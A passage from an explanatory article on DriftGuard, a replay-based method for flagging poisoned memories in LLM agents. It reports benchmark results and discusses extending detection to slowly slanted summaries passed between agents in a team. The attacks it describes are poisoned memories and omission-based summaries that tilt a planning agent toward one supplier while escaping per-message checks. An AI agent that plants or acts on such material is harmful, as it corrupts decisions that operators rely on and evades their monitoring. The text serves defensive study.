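- whether the next action changed;
- whether a successful attack disappeared;
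- whether a policy violation disappeared;
- whether a failed task now succeeded.

Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result, because the agent's behavior varies by chance. Testing every memory this way during normal operation would take too long, so they use the replays to train a second model. That model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, estimates the four probabilities from the information available to the agent before it acts. A memory's risk score is the largest of the four.

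On three benchmarks of poisoned memories, DriftGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, but harmful memories were rare, so many alarms would still be false. On the hardest benchmark, with agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, about 4% of memories caused drift. DriftGuard caught 55% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate, so only about one in five flagged memories was harmful. By the same calculation, just under half of the flagged memories were harmful on the easiest benchmark. DriftGuard still ranked memories better than Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did when given the same information.

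On one benchmark, removing the agent's recent history lowered average precision, which measures how well the ranking puts harmful memories first, from 0.61 to 0.47. The same memory can be harmless in one situation and decisive in another, so a defender can't judge it reliably from its text alone.

### From memories to messages

When a planning agent stores every summary it receives, those messages become memories, and the company could neutralize one and replay the next purchasing decision. Pan and colleagues did not test messages between agents, though, and three differences make slow drift in messages harder to trace.

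One problem is that other agents may have stored and repeated the hostile content by the time the monitor raises an alarm, so neutralizing one message leaves its effects in place elsewhere. The defender would have to replay the whole team's activity from the moment the message arrived, which takes far more computation and adds more random variation.

Correcting a slanted summary is also difficult. DriftGuard's rewriting step removes suspected instructions or false associations, but a summary that merely omits A's late delivery contains nothing to remove. The company would need a trusted agent to write a new summary from the same documents.

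A slow drift may not depend on any single message. If 100 slightly tilted summaries together lead the planning agent to choose A, removing any one of them probably changes nothing, so testing messages one at a time would flag none of them. The defender should instead test each suspected agent by replacing everything it has sent since the estimated start of the drift. For a team of 50 agents, this takes at most 50 comparisons instead of many thousands.

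Each comparison may need many replays. Three are enough when a poisoned memory changes the outcome nearly every time. But if the research agent's messages raise supplier A's chance of getting an order only from 50% to 55%, the company would need about 1,600 replays with the original messages and another 1,600 with the replacements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same random seeds in both sets could reduce this number, as could measuring how strongly the planning agent prefers A instead of recording only which supplier it chooses.
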